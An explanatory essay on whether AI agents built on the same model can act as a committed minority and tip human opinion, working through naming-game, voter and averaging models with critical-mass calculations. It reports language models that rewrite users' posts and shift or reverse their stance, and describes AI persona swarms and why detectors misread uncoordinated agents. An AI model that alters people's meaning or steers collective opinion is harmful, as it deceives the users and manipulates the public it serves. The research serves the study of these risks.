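# Can AI agents with a shared bias tip human opinion?

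## The argument and the terms it uses

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people influence each other's views, and how that influence leads a whole population to agree, divide or suddenly reverse its opinion. The participants used to be people, apart from some crude bots. Programs built on language models now post and reply in online groups too, and many run on the same few models. If these programs all lean the same way, they might act as a committed minority, a small group that overturns the majority's view by never changing its own.

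Suppose a city has an online forum with 4,000 residents, and over a year 400 AI agents join. A shopkeeper runs one to answer questions about deliveries. A retired teacher runs one that summarises long threads and adds a comment at the end. A student started one for fun and forgot about it. The owners don't know each other, but they all picked the same underlying model because it was cheap and worked well. Then somebody proposes closing the main street to cars. Most residents are against it. No owner gave an agent instructions about streets or cars, yet 340 of the 400 agents write in favour of the closure. They use different tones and arguments, and they are still writing in favour a month later. The residents' majority may then hold, shrink a little, or collapse.

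The case is invented, but its elements exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deployment of AI agents rose sharply during 2025 and kept rising into 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counts about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents post, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Moltbook has no human members, so it shows that agents gather in large numbers but not whether they can shift human opinion.

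### Models, agents and networks

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its internal network affect one another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the stage at which developers repeatedly adjust those weights using examples. After training, a company can run the same set of weights for any number of customers at once. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose an action and then carries it out. On a forum, the actions are posting, replying and voting.

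Four hundred owners who never spoke to each other can end up with one view because their agents run on identical weights. Each owner adds only a name, a page of instructions and perhaps a tool or two. A model's leaning is the position it tends to take on a question before any other participant has given a view, and it determines the agent's position where the owner's instructions don't cover the question. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) use "primary algorithmic monoculture" for agents that act alike although they have nothing to gain from matching, and "strategic monoculture" for agents that become more or less alike because they benefit from it. The street case requires only primary monoculture, since no agent gains by agreeing with the other 399.

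Researchers represent a population as a network to work out who influences whom. Each participant is a node, and a link joins two nodes if one can influence the other, for example because one reads the other's posts. A node's neighbours are the nodes it is linked to. A hub is a node with far more links than most, such as a moderator or a very popular poster. In the simplest model, called a well-mixed population, anyone can meet anyone. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, treats this model as the baseline because researchers can usually solve its equations exactly. Real forums are not well-mixed, because most members read only a few threads and a few people.

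An AI agent is one more node in the drawing. AI can also change what passes along the links, as when a resident asks an assistant to polish a post and the assistant slightly shifts its meaning before the neighbours read it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) contrasts earlier models that treat AI systems as nodes with fixed opinions with its own model, in which AI transforms the opinions that people exchange. The argument about committed minorities concerns AI agents as nodes.

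### Opinions, conventions and two kinds of change

An opinion is a person's or agent's position on a question. Models usually reduce it to one of two options, such as for and against, or to a number from 0 to 1. An AI agent's opinion here is just the position its text takes, and the argument doesn't depend on whether the agent has any conviction. For people, Starnini's review distinguishes private opinions, which they keep to themselves, from public ones, which they share. The two can differ under pressure to conform. A resident who stops arguing against the closure may also still oppose it but be tired of arguing.

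A convention is a behaviour that benefits people only if others do the same. Baronchelli (2017), in *The Emergence of Consensus*, describes it as a pattern that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". Driving on the left and calling junk email "spam" are both conventions. Drivers keep left because anyone who deviates alone comes off worse, and they don't have to believe that the left is better.

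People switch conventions and opinions for different reasons, even though simulations often represent both as a choice between A and B. If half the people someone deals with start using a new name for a thing, the old name works less well for that person. Once they switch, it also works a bit less well for everyone they deal with, which encourages more switching. A resident who changes their mind about a street gets no comparable benefit, except perhaps the satisfaction of fitting in.

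Strictly, consensus means that everybody holds the same opinion or follows the same convention, but in practice researchers accept agreement among most of the population. Baronchelli separates consensus that an authority imposes from consensus that emerges without one. He includes shared psychological biases among the ways a group can settle on one option, since people with the same bias pick the same option without communicating. The 340 agents fit that description fairly well, because they agreed with each other before any of them had posted.

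A population can leave a consensus gradually or by tipping. Suppose somebody adds agents in favour of the closure a few at a time and measures residents' support after each addition. In a gradual shift, each batch changes average support modestly, and none has a much larger effect than the one before. In tipping, the first batches change almost nothing, and then one more small batch ends the majority. The smallest committed fraction that does this is the critical mass.

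*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument for a population of ordinary AI agents joined by stubborn ones that never switch sides. While the stubborn agents are few, the population has two stable states, one on each side of the question, with an unstable state between them. As the ratio of stubborn to ordinary agents rises, the stable state on the opposing side becomes less stable, and at a critical ratio it merges with the unstable state and both disappear. A population that was in that state then moves to the stubborn agents' side. In a gradual shift, the population has only one stable state throughout, which moves continuously as the influence on the population grows.

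In a simulation that involves chance, the threshold is less sharp, so researchers need a rule for locating it. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) starts with a population of AI agents that agree on one convention and makes a fixed fraction of them always produce a rival convention. It repeats this 200 times for each fraction. The critical fraction is the smallest one at which the population switches to the rival convention in at least half of the runs before the simulation ends.

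### The four premises

With these terms the argument is short.

1. **Shared leaning.** AI agents that run on the same or similar models tend to take the same position on a question.
2. **Commitment.** They hold that position persistently enough, whatever other participants write, to count as committed.
3. **Influence.** They supply a large enough share of the influence that people receive.
4. **Tipping.** Human opinion tips when a committed minority passes the critical mass.

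Therefore, a bias that AI agents share can change what a human population believes, with no plan behind the change.

The conclusion is most striking when the agents lean against an established majority, as in the street case. If most residents had wanted the closure from the start, the agents would have had no majority to overturn.

Without the shared leaning, the agents might still be influential, but 200 of them would write for the closure and 200 against, so their efforts would roughly cancel. A leaning gives the group a direction only when many agents share it.

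Leaning and commitment are easy to confuse. An agent's leaning is the position it starts with, and its commitment is whether it keeps that position. An agent that starts out in favour of the closure but changes its mind after three good replies has a leaning but no commitment. On a forum with thousands of opponents, it could soon be arguing their side, and the residents would then have tipped the agents. The equations in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* also separate the two, with one term for a bias that acts on the ordinary agents and a separate count of the stubborn ones. The critical ratio depends on the bias, so a leaning can make a population easier or harder to tip without being a commitment.

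The influence premise is about what people read, which the number of accounts measures poorly. The 340 agents in favour are just under 8% of the forum's 4,400 accounts. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites the best-known experiments with people, from 2018, as evidence that human conventions tip. Those experiments put the critical mass at about 25%, so by headcount the agents fall well short. But suppose each agent posts ten times a day and each resident once. The agents in favour then write 3,400 of the day's 8,000 posts, and a resident who reads posts at random would find the agents' view in 42% of them, even if no resident shared it. Ten posts from one account probably carry less weight with a reader than ten posts from ten neighbours.

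A large number of posts can also make a campaign look more influential than it was. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites the Russian Internet Research Agency's operation on Twitter in 2016. The agency posted a great deal, but one percent of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout.

"Large enough" also has no definite meaning until the tipping premise sets a threshold. The argument depends heavily on this premise, which is about human opinion, whereas the 2018 experiments concern conventions. Different things make people switch conventions and opinions, which is a reason not to apply the experimental result to opinion without further evidence. People might also repeat the agents' views in public while many of them privately disagree, and this would not establish the conclusion,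 which is about belief.

If the tipping premise is false and human opinion shifts gradually, a weaker form of the conclusion still holds. Committed agents with a common leaning would pull the average opinion towards their side, by an amount that grows with their share of the influence. There would be no sudden collapse, but there would also be no safe number of agents, because a gradual shift has no threshold to stay below.

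### A shared bias and a campaign

To a resident, the street thread might look like an information operation, which is researchers' term for an organised campaign to manipulate public opinion on social media. Schroeder and colleagues most fear a version in which one adversary runs thousands of AI personas that pass for separate citizens, which they call a swarm. Like the forum's agents, a swarm has many voices pushing in one direction, and people can make the same mistake about both. They take agreement among many sources as evidence, but it is good evidence only if the sources reached their views independently. When 340 agents with different owners run on one model, they are closer to one source than to 340 on a question the owners never thought about.

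The main difference between a campaign and the forum is intent. Somebody chose the campaign's direction and wants the result, whereas the agents' position on the street is a by-product of training that might surprise their owners. A campaign also depends on concealment, because its personas work only while readers take them for unconnected people. The shopkeeper's agent will lean the same way even if it is labeled as AI and shows its owner's name.

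Central control distinguishes the cases less clearly. A campaign's operator can change the message across all the accounts at once or end the campaign, and nobody on the forum can do that. But a campaign can be coordinated with very little central control. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) simulated information operations and found that merely telling agents which others shared their goal produced almost as much coordination as letting them deliberate and vote. Somebody had still given those agents their goal, so intent remains the better way to tell the cases apart.

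However, a model's developer could deliberately train a leaning into it, or a platform could deliberately write one into the instructions of an AI system that all its users rely on. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* reports that simple changes to a model's instructions are enough to control the bias it adds to people's messages, which gives platforms a way to influence opinion. If somebody did the same to the forum's model, the owners would still be innocent and the thread would look the same, but its bias would now be deliberate.

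An outside observer would have trouble telling these cases apart. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that when agents are coordinated, each message looks organic and the influence shows only in the aggregate. The same is true when nobody coordinates them. According to Schroeder and colleagues, many detection methods search for accounts whose activity is too similar to have arisen independently. These methods assume that independent accounts differ. But when hundreds of owners rent the same model, their accounts can resemble each other without any coordination, and a detector that flags them as a campaign would be wrong about the cause.

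## Committed minorities and the critical mass

Whether 340 like-minded agents can overturn a majority depends on their share of the population and how firmly they hold their view, whether or not anyone coordinated them. The idea that a small group can do it comes largely from the naming game, a model of how people settle on a word without anyone deciding for them. With two words and a committed group, the critical mass in this game is just under 10% of the population, but that figure changes a lot under different rules.

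### One meeting at a time

Suppose the city has a new footbridge, and residents call it either the Arch or the Bow. Some know only the Arch (A), some only the Bow (B), and some both (AB). At each step, two people meet at random, one as speaker and one as listener. The speaker says the name they know, or picks one by coin toss if they know both. If the listener knows that name, both of them forget the other name. If not, the listener learns it and the speaker's names don't change.

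Say Ana knows only the name "the Arch" and Ben knows only "the Bow". Whichever of them speaks, the other learns a second name.

Next Ana meets Cleo, who knows both names. If Ana speaks, Cleo recognises the Arch and drops the Bow. If Cleo speaks, she picks a name by coin toss. If she says the Arch, Ana recognises it and Cleo drops the Bow. If she says the Bow, which Ana has never heard, Ana adds it and both women then know both names.

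If Cleo meets Dan, who also knows both names, Dan will recognise whichever one she says. They both then keep that name and drop the other.

Ben therefore needs at least two meetings to switch from the Bow to the Arch, one to learn the new name and one to drop the old. If he meets a Bow speaker in between, he drops the new name and has to start again. Baronchelli calls this complex contagion, as opposed to simple contagion, where a single exposure can be enough. The need for repeated exposure protects a majority, because most of the people Ben meets while he knows both names will use the majority's name.

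### Adding people who never change

*The Naming Game in Social Networks* (2010), by Lu, Korniss and Szymanski, used committed agents to break a stalemate between communities that had settled on different words. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011), Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues asked whether such agents could also convert a population in which everyone else started with the opposing opinion. They used the standard definition of a committed agent, which influences others by the usual rules but is immune to influence. An agent committed to A always says A, and does not add B to its vocabulary when it hears it. It speaks no more often than other agents, and its words carry no extra weight.

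Let p be the committed share of the population. Let n_A, n_B and n_AB be the shares of uncommitted people who know only A, only B, or both. The four shares add up to 1, so n_AB = 1 − p − n_A − n_B. For a very large well-mixed population, Xie and colleagues derive two equations:

dn_A/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_A n_AB + (3/2) p n_AB

dn_B/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_B n_AB − p n_B

The left sides are the rates at which the two groups grow or shrink. One unit of time, or round, contains as many meetings as there are people, so on average each person speaks once and listens once. Each product on the right is the chance of one kind of meeting multiplied by the number of people the group gains or loses from it.

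- **−n_A n_B** appears in both equations. When an A speaks to a B, the B group loses a member, who now knows both names. When a B speaks to an A, the A group loses one.
- **n_AB²** covers meetings between two undecided people. Half of these meetings send both people to A and half send both to B, so each group gains one person per meeting on average.
- **n_A n_AB** covers an A speaking to an undecided person, who joins A. When the undecided person speaks instead, A is as likely to gain the speaker as to lose the listener, and the two effects cancel. **n_B n_AB** does the same for B.
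- **(3/2) p n_AB** covers undecided people who meet committed agents. If the agent speaks, the person always joins A. If the person speaks, they say A half the time and then drop B, which adds the extra half. If they say B, nothing happens.
- **−p n_B** covers a committed agent speaking to a B, who becomes undecided. A B who speaks to a committed agent achieves nothing.

Without the two terms that contain p, the equations would be symmetric in A and B. The committed group's only direct effects are to make supporters of B doubt and to win doubters over to A.

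### Why there is a threshold

At the start every uncommitted person knows only B. The committed agents create waverers at the rate p n_B, and the majority wins them back at the rate n_B n_AB. The rates are equal when the share of waverers is about p. A small committed group therefore keeps only a few people wavering, and the majority keeps winning them back. When the committed group is larger, more people waver and more of them go over to A, who then speak for A themselves and create further waverers.

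To find where this gets out of hand, Xie and colleagues look for steady states, in which both speeds are zero. A steady state is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows, as with a pencil balanced on its point. The state in which everyone uses A is always stable. Any other steady state has a B share of z², where z solves

z³ − (2 − p/2) z + 1 + p/2 = 0.

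For a small p this equation has two usable solutions, one for a stable state with a B majority and one for an unstable state. They approach each other as p rises, merge at p = 9.789%, and then disappear. Solving the equation for several committed shares shows the approach:

| Committed to A | Only B (stable state) | Know both (stable state) | Won over to A (stable state) | Only B (unstable state) |
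|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| 5% | 89% | 5.5% | 0.9% | 45% |
| 7.7% | 80% | 9.5% | 2.8% | 52% |
| 9% | 74% | 12% | 4.9% | 57% |
| 9.79% | 65% | 16% | 9.6% | 65% |

The gap between the two B columns is roughly the majority's safety margin. With 5% committed, B would have to fall from 89% to about 45% before the population stopped recovering. With 9% committed, a fall from 74% to about 57% would be enough. At the threshold there is no margin left, although the committed minority has won over fewer than one person in ten. Because 65% of the population still uses only B at that point, a poll taken just before the collapse would show a comfortable majority.

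The 7.7% row represents the street case from the previous section, where 340 of the 4,400 accounts are agents. If those agents never changed their opinion and everyone else followed the rules of the naming game, the majority would shrink to 80% and stay there.

In a run of the equations with p = 0.05, the B group starts at 95%, falls to 89% and stays there. With p = 0.12, it starts at 88% and falls to about 65% after 9 rounds, 51% after 19 and 2% after 34. The decline is slowest in the middle, at about 1.4 percentage points a round, because the population is passing close to where the two vanished states merged. Someone checking after ten rounds could easily conclude that support was levelling off.

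### How long it takes

The equations leave out chance. Below the threshold, a long enough run of chance meetings will eventually push a finite population past the unstable state, and A then takes over. Xie and colleagues find that the average wait grows exponentially with the number of people, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait. If 100 people took 1,000 rounds, 200 would take about a million and 400 about a trillion. Closer to the threshold, the wait grows more slowly with population size. Halving the distance to the threshold cuts the exponent to about a third.

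Above the threshold, the time needed to overturn the majority opinion grows only with the logarithm of the population. Going from 4,400 people to 44,000 would lengthen it by about a quarter. So in a sizeable forum, a committed minority above the critical mass overturns the majority opinion fairly soon, while a smaller one would take longer than anyone will wait.

The time a committed minority has can matter more than whether it reaches the critical mass. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, the committed agents move by swapping places with their neighbours. Given enough time, tipping then became practically inevitable in many of the set-ups, so the researchers studied how fast it happened. They found that the agents' movement sped it up most. Although an AI agent can keep posting for years, a council will probably vote on the street within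 months.

### Rules that move the threshold

In the game so far, the speaker learns from each meeting too. Cleo says "the Arch", sees that Ana recognises it, and drops the Bow. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, let only the listener change. The threshold falls to 7 − 4√3, or about 7.2%, because the majority wins back waverers at half the previous rate, while committed agents still make B people doubt at the same rate. A waverer can no longer return to B by saying the word and seeing that the listener recognises it.

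The original rule resembles a conversation between people, while the listener-only rule resembles a broadcast. Posting to silent readers is more like a broadcast, though replies and votes bring back some of the conversation. In the street case, the 340 agents, at 7.7%, are too few to tip opinion under the original rule but enough under the listener-only rule. Because the critical mass depends so much on which rule is used, it can't settle whether a real forum is safe.

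Mistry and colleagues also let people differ in how often they speak. If commitment is unrelated to talkativeness, the threshold stays at 7.2%. If the committed are the most talkative members, it drops to about 0.1% of the population, or 0.2% in simulations with 10,000 agents. Measured as a share of speech, the threshold is about the same, because the most talkative 0.1% do about 7% of all the speaking by the paper's formula for activity. So in this model the critical mass is a share of what people hear, and headcount matters only when everyone speaks equally often. The 340 street agents, who wrote 3,400 of the forum's 8,000 daily posts in the earlier example, would be far above it, though the model assumes that listeners give full weight to repeated posts from one account.

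Commitment itself can wear out. Campaigners get tired, or start to see the other side's point. Niu, Doyle and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus formation*, made committed agents give up after hearing the opposing word w times in a row. The critical mass then follows a simple formula closely:

p_c ≈ 0.098 + 0.3 × 0.815^w

If a single contrary word is enough to end an agent's commitment, the committed group must make up about 34% of the population to tip it. The group needs 21% if it takes five contrary words in a row, and 14% if it takes ten. Baronchelli puts the range for varied degrees of commitment at 10% to 40%. A group that falls short does worse than a permanently committed one would, since its members eventually give up and the population returns to complete agreement on B. Uneven firmness raises the requirement further, because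 the easily swayed members soon leave and only the firmer ones remain to persuade everyone else.

### Waverers, memory and divided majorities

People who change sides must first know both words, so the habits of people who know both matter a great deal. In *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014) varied two of these habits in the listener-only game.

Propensity is the chance that an undecided speaker says A, which is normally one half. It might be higher if undecided people repeat whatever they think is more widely accepted. Thompson and colleagues studied propensity without committed agents and found that it pulls the population towards the favoured word. With a committed group added to their equations, the critical mass falls from 7.2% to 4.6% if undecided people say A 60% of the time, and to 2.5% if they say it 70% of the time. It rises to 10.3%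 if they say B 60% of the time. Agents could therefore lower the critical mass just by making their view look popular, provided that undecided people follow apparent popularity.

Stickiness (s) is the chance that an undecided listener stays undecided after hearing a word. A little stickiness weakens the majority, which depends on winning back its own doubters. Thompson and colleagues' formula gives a critical mass of 4.6% at s = 0.25, falling towards zero as s approaches one half. Above one half, more stickiness makes it harder for the committed minority to win. Most people end up knowing both words and staying that way unless the committed share exceeds 2s − 1, which is 20% at s = 0.6 and 50% at s = 0.75. For a footbridge, this mixed outcome would mean a city where nearly everybody knows both names and doesn't mind. For the street, it would mean residents who now think both sides have a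 point, so the agents could destroy the majority against closure without creating one in favour.

Unlike the players in these games, people in the model used in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) remember how often they heard a word. Each person recalls the last M words they heard and says the most frequent one. According to the paper's supplementary materials, the critical mass is a little over 10% when M is 4, 24.2% when M is 12 and 40% when M is 100. It does not change with population size between 1,000 and 100,000 people.

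A longer memory helps the majority because chance runs of the new word have less effect. Suppose a quarter of the words a person hears are the new one. The chance that the new word makes up more than half of the last four is about 5%. For the last twelve it is 1.4%, and for the last hundred it is practically zero. Newcomers, who have heard few words so far, should therefore be easier to turn than people with a long history of the old word. Centola and colleagues chose a memory of 12 words because it predicted about 80% of what people did in their experiments. The results of those experiments fit this model and contradict the 10% predictions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) estimated a critical mass for each of seven AI models, and none of the estimates fell in the human range of 21% to 25%.

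A united majority is also harder to overturn than a divided one. In *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities*, Pickering, Szymanski and Lim (2015) divided the uncommitted agents among many words instead of giving them all the same one. The more words there were, the fewer committed agents were needed to win, and in the extreme case a fixed number was enough no matter how large the population was. Residents who all want to keep the street as it is would be harder to sway than residents who oppose the closure but each support a different plan, such as a one-way system, a lower speed limit or parking permits.

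### What the models take for granted

All of these models assume commitment from the start. Xie's agents never yield by definition, and Niu's yield only after a number of contrary words that the researchers chose. Simulations with language models often assume commitment too, as *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* does. Such a simulation can show how many committed agents it takes to tip a population, but it can't show that an AI agent with a leaning would behave like a committed agent. The difference matters in Niu's formula, where an agent that writes in favour of the closure only until the first good objection belongs near the 34% end of the scale.

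In the basic game, people outside the committed group have no preference between the two words and start with B only because it is established. Centola and colleagues made one word worth more than the other. A committed minority could still overturn the old word when people valued it twice as much as the new one, and less than 10% was enough when they valued the new word twice as much. Many residents oppose the closure for their own reasons, such as a shop that depends on passing cars, which should raise the share of committed agents needed to tip opinion. Some residents may be as unwilling to change their minds as the agents. Niu and colleagues put committed groups on both sides and found that when the two were fairly evenly matched, the result depended largely on the uncommitted people's initial opinions.

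Bias could also work in the agents' favour. Zhang, Lim and colleagues (2011), in *Social Influencing and Associated Random Walk Models*, compared committed agents with an outside influence, such as mass media, that nudges undecided people towards A. The committed agents produced a tipping point, while the outside influence dominated the outcome as the population grew. Undecided residents might face both kinds of pressure if they ask an assistant that runs on the same model as the forum's agents.

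The assumption that agreement is rewarded fits the street closure worst. Centola and colleagues built it in explicitly: they paid participants ten cents for each match and deducted ten cents for each mismatch. Xie's version involves no money, but a successful match still makes both people forget the alternative. Xie and colleagues consider their model suitable where people lose little by switching, where they change without deliberating, or where they want general agreement as well as influence. Naming a footbridge meets all three conditions. But a resident who has twice heard the case for closing the street has no reason to forget their own case against it. Without the rule that a match erases the other view, there may be no threshold at which the majority collapses.

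## Models in which opinion shifts without a tipping point

The naming game has a critical mass because its majority keeps winning back people who waver. In the voter model, people copy each other and hold one opinion at a time, so nobody wavers, and even a few committed agents eventually win if they face no committed opposition. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people average the opinions around them with their own original opinion, so committed agents move the average only part of the way toward their view. Neither model has a threshold, so whether the street agents need a critical mass depends on how residents respond to one another.

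### Copying one person at a time

At each step of the voter model, a randomly chosen person adopts the opinion of another randomly chosen person. If the person chosen to update is a committed agent, nothing changes. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner solved this model for a well-mixed population in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007).

Suppose every resident opposes the street closure at first, and committed agents in favour make up a share p of all accounts. Let o be the share of accounts against, and n the share belonging to residents who have come round. An opponent switches after picking an agent or a convert, and a convert switches back after picking an opponent:

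do/dt = −o(p + n) + n o = −p o

The terms with n cancel because an opponent is as likely to copy a convert as a convert is to copy an opponent. Residents keep changing each other's minds without changing the totals, so only the agents' influence shifts overall opinion. After t rounds, the share against is (1 − p)e^(−pt), which falls to 37% of its starting value in 1/p rounds.

For the 340 street agents, p is 7.7% and 1/p is 13 rounds. The majority against the closure disappears after 8 rounds. It would last 68 rounds with 44 agents and about 760 with four. The voter model differs most from the naming game below the naming game's threshold. When 5% of the population is committed, the majority settles at 89% in the naming game but falls from 95% to 17% within 34 rounds in the voter model.

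Even if a biased voter eventually wins everyone over, it can take a very long time when people copy only their neighbours. Mobilia (2003), in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, put one biased voter among infinitely many ordinary ones. When the voters stand in a line or on a flat grid, the biased voter eventually wins everyone over. On the grid, though, halving the remaining disagreement requires squaring the elapsed time, for instance from a thousand rounds to a million. In three dimensions, the biased voter never wins everyone over, and its influence fades with distance.

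### Committed agents on both sides

Once there are committed agents on both sides, nobody wins. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner show that average opinion settles at the ratio of the two committed groups:

share in favour = Z₊ / (Z₊ + Z₋)

Z₊ and Z₋ are the numbers of committed agents for and against. The number of ordinary people doesn't appear in the formula, so it doesn't affect the result. Of the forum's 400 AI agents, 340 favour the closure. If the other 60 opposed it just as persistently and all 4,000 residents were open to persuasion, the whole forum would end up 85% in favour, the same split as among the agents.

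The outcome is very different if some residents will never accept the closure, because a majority's only lasting protection in this model is its own committed members. If there are 960 such residents, they and the 60 agents make 1,020 committed opponents, and support settles at 340/1,360, or 25%. Adding the 340 agents 100 at a time would raise support from zero to 8.9%, then to 16.4% and then to 22.7%. Each hundred would add slightly less than the one before, and none would set off a collapse.

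Support also fluctuates around the ratio, and Mobilia and colleagues found that the size of the swings depends on the number of committed agents rather than their share of the population. With a hundred on each side, support typically strays about 3.5 percentage points from one half, whether the population is a hundred thousand or ten million. With one on each side, every split is equally likely. They note that winners of US presidential elections from 1876 on took between 48% and 61% of the vote, far from unanimity, and that their simulated voters can produce a similar distribution of votes. This is weak evidence for the model, since many other models also prevent unanimity.

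### When a group's influence is out of proportion to its size

In the voter model, a view that 10% of people hold is twice as influential as one that 5% hold. In *Breaking co-existence*, Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) instead make a view's influence proportional to its share of the population raised to a power q. If q is 2, doubling a group's size quadruples its influence, so small groups have little influence. This happens if people consult two others and switch only when both disagree with them. If q is below 1, small groups have more influence than their size suggests.

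The value of q determines whether there is a threshold. The table gives the long-run result of the equation for the 340 street agents when every resident starts out opposed.

| q | Basis for the value | Critical mass | Accounts in favour in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | Experiments on social influence | None | 57% |
| 1 | The voter model | None | 100% |
| 1.31 | Research on the dynamics of languages | 7.2% | 100% |
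| 2 | Two others must agree | 17.2% | 8.5% |

At q = 2 the agents convert almost nobody, since they account for 7.7 of the 8.5 percentage points themselves. At q = 1.31 the same number of agents is just above the critical mass and converts everyone. At q = 0.46 no number of agents can convert everyone, because the last few opponents are too influential to disappear. The 57% also overstates the agents' effect. With q below 1 this model drifts to an even split without any committed agents, so the agents add only seven points.

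The exponents estimated from human data fall on both sides of 1. Kitching and colleagues take 0.46 and 0.24 from experiments by the psychologist Latané, and 1.31 from work on languages. A language is a convention, so a value above 1 makes sense there. None of these figures comes from political opinions in online forums. If opinions there behave more like Latané's cases, the street agents face no threshold, but they also can't produce unanimity.

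A model can have a critical share of committed agents without having a tipping point. Kitching and colleagues also study a version in which half the people privately prefer one side and half prefer the other. Someone who meets the opposite view adopts it with probability (1 + ε)/2 if they prefer it and (1 − ε)/2 if they don't. Committed agents on one side achieve unanimity once their share reaches 2ε²/(1 + ε²). With ε = 0.2, people accept the view they prefer 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time, and the critical share is 7.7%. As the agents' share rises towards that level, the opposing camp shrinks smoothly to nothing.

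### Averaging with an original opinion

The voter model allows only two opinions, and people drop theirs completely when they switch. A resident who reads a good argument for closing the street is more likely to become somewhat less opposed. The Friedkin–Johnsen model represents this by treating an opinion as a number from 0 to 1. In each round, person i updates it as follows:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W_ij x_j(t)

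Here x_i(0) is person i's original opinion, and λ_i is their stubbornness, the weight they keep on that opinion. W_ij is the share of i's attention that goes to person j, and these shares add up to 1. A person with λ_i = 0 has no attachment to their original opinion, and one with λ_i = 1 is a committed agent.

To see what AI agents do in this model, suppose all residents are equally stubborn and equally influential among themselves. Their original opinions average h. Each gives a share a of their attention to AI agents that always express the opinion ν, and the rest to other residents. The residents' average x stops changing when

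x = λh + (1 − λ)[(1 − a)x + aν]

Collecting the terms in x and subtracting h gives the shift:

x − h = (1 − λ)a / (λ + (1 − λ)a) × (ν − h)

The fraction compares the agents' influence on each resident, which has weight (1 − λ)a, with the influence of the original opinions, which has weight λ. Other residents' opinions have no separate weight in the final average because they only pass on these two influences.

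With λ = 0.3 and a = 0.1, the fraction is 0.07/0.37, or 19%. If residents originally average 0.3 on the closure and the agents express 0.9, the average rises to 0.41, so residents still oppose the closure on average, but less firmly. The attention share, a, would have to rise from 10% to 21% to bring the average to the midpoint of 0.5.

| Attention share of AI agents | Shift if λ = 0.1 | Shift if λ = 0.3 | Shift if λ = 0.6 |
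|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% of the gap | 2% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 47% | 19% | 6% |
| 20% | 64% | 32% | 12% |
| 42% | 79% | 49% | 22% |

The last row uses the street agents' share of posts from the earlier example, which would apply only if residents gave every post equal weight. Each additional percentage point of attention shifts opinion less than the one before, so the first few points matter most. If residents were not stubborn, any attention share above zero would bring them all the way to the agents' opinion, just as committed agents who all hold one opinion win in the voter model.

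Most of the shift is indirect. The agents close only 7% of the gap in the first round. The other 12 percentage points come later, as residents hear from neighbours whose opinions have already moved a little. With these values, residents complete 90% of the shift within five rounds.

The model has a better experimental record than most. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) reports that experiments have validated it for small and medium-sized groups. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) repeats Friedkin and Bullo's judgement that no other framework has gone through a consistent series of experiments with people. A forum of 4,000 is a different setting, and λ is hard to know there. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) sets λ to 0.5 for its neutral participants, to balance conviction and influence evenly. With that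 value, a 10% attention share closes 9% of the gap instead of 19%.

### AI that edits people's posts

AI can also influence a forum by rewriting what people post. LinkedIn offered a button that did this for more than two years. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues measured how such edits change the opinion a text expresses, then added the edits to the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

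Nine models were given human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including gun control, atheism and school uniforms. They were told to improve an existing post or turn an argument into one, while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Five automatic classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts that people had labelled. Together they classified about 87% of the original Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments correctly.

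Edits moved the score in a consistent direction on most topics. Google's gemma-3-12b, for example, pushed Twitter posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The other models behaved similarly, though in a few cases the bias was too small to distinguish from chance. Models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with their edits (0.41). When asked directly, models expressed a positive view of atheism, but they tended to edit posts against it. So a survey of models' opinions could miss some of the bias they add to other people's writing, or even suggest the wrong direction for it.

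These results exclude edits that reversed a post's stance, because a user would be unlikely to publish them. Such reversals were common on some topics. Gemma-3-12b turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts in favour, and only 0.4% the other way. For gpt-5.6-luna, the one proprietary model in the study, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. In some reversals, the model seems to have missed sarcasm. For example, one user wrote in mock alarm about cracking ice, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and a model rewrote the post as an earnest warning about the Arctic.

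Tsirtsis and colleagues describe an edit with a simple formula. If a person's opinion is x, readers see

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here m, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the original opinion the AI keeps, and ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. With m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8, the AI shifts the opinion in a post from 0.3 to 0.35. The same formula covers AI that explains posts to readers, as Grok does on X. In that case, x is the opinion in the post and f(x) is the opinion that the explanation supports.

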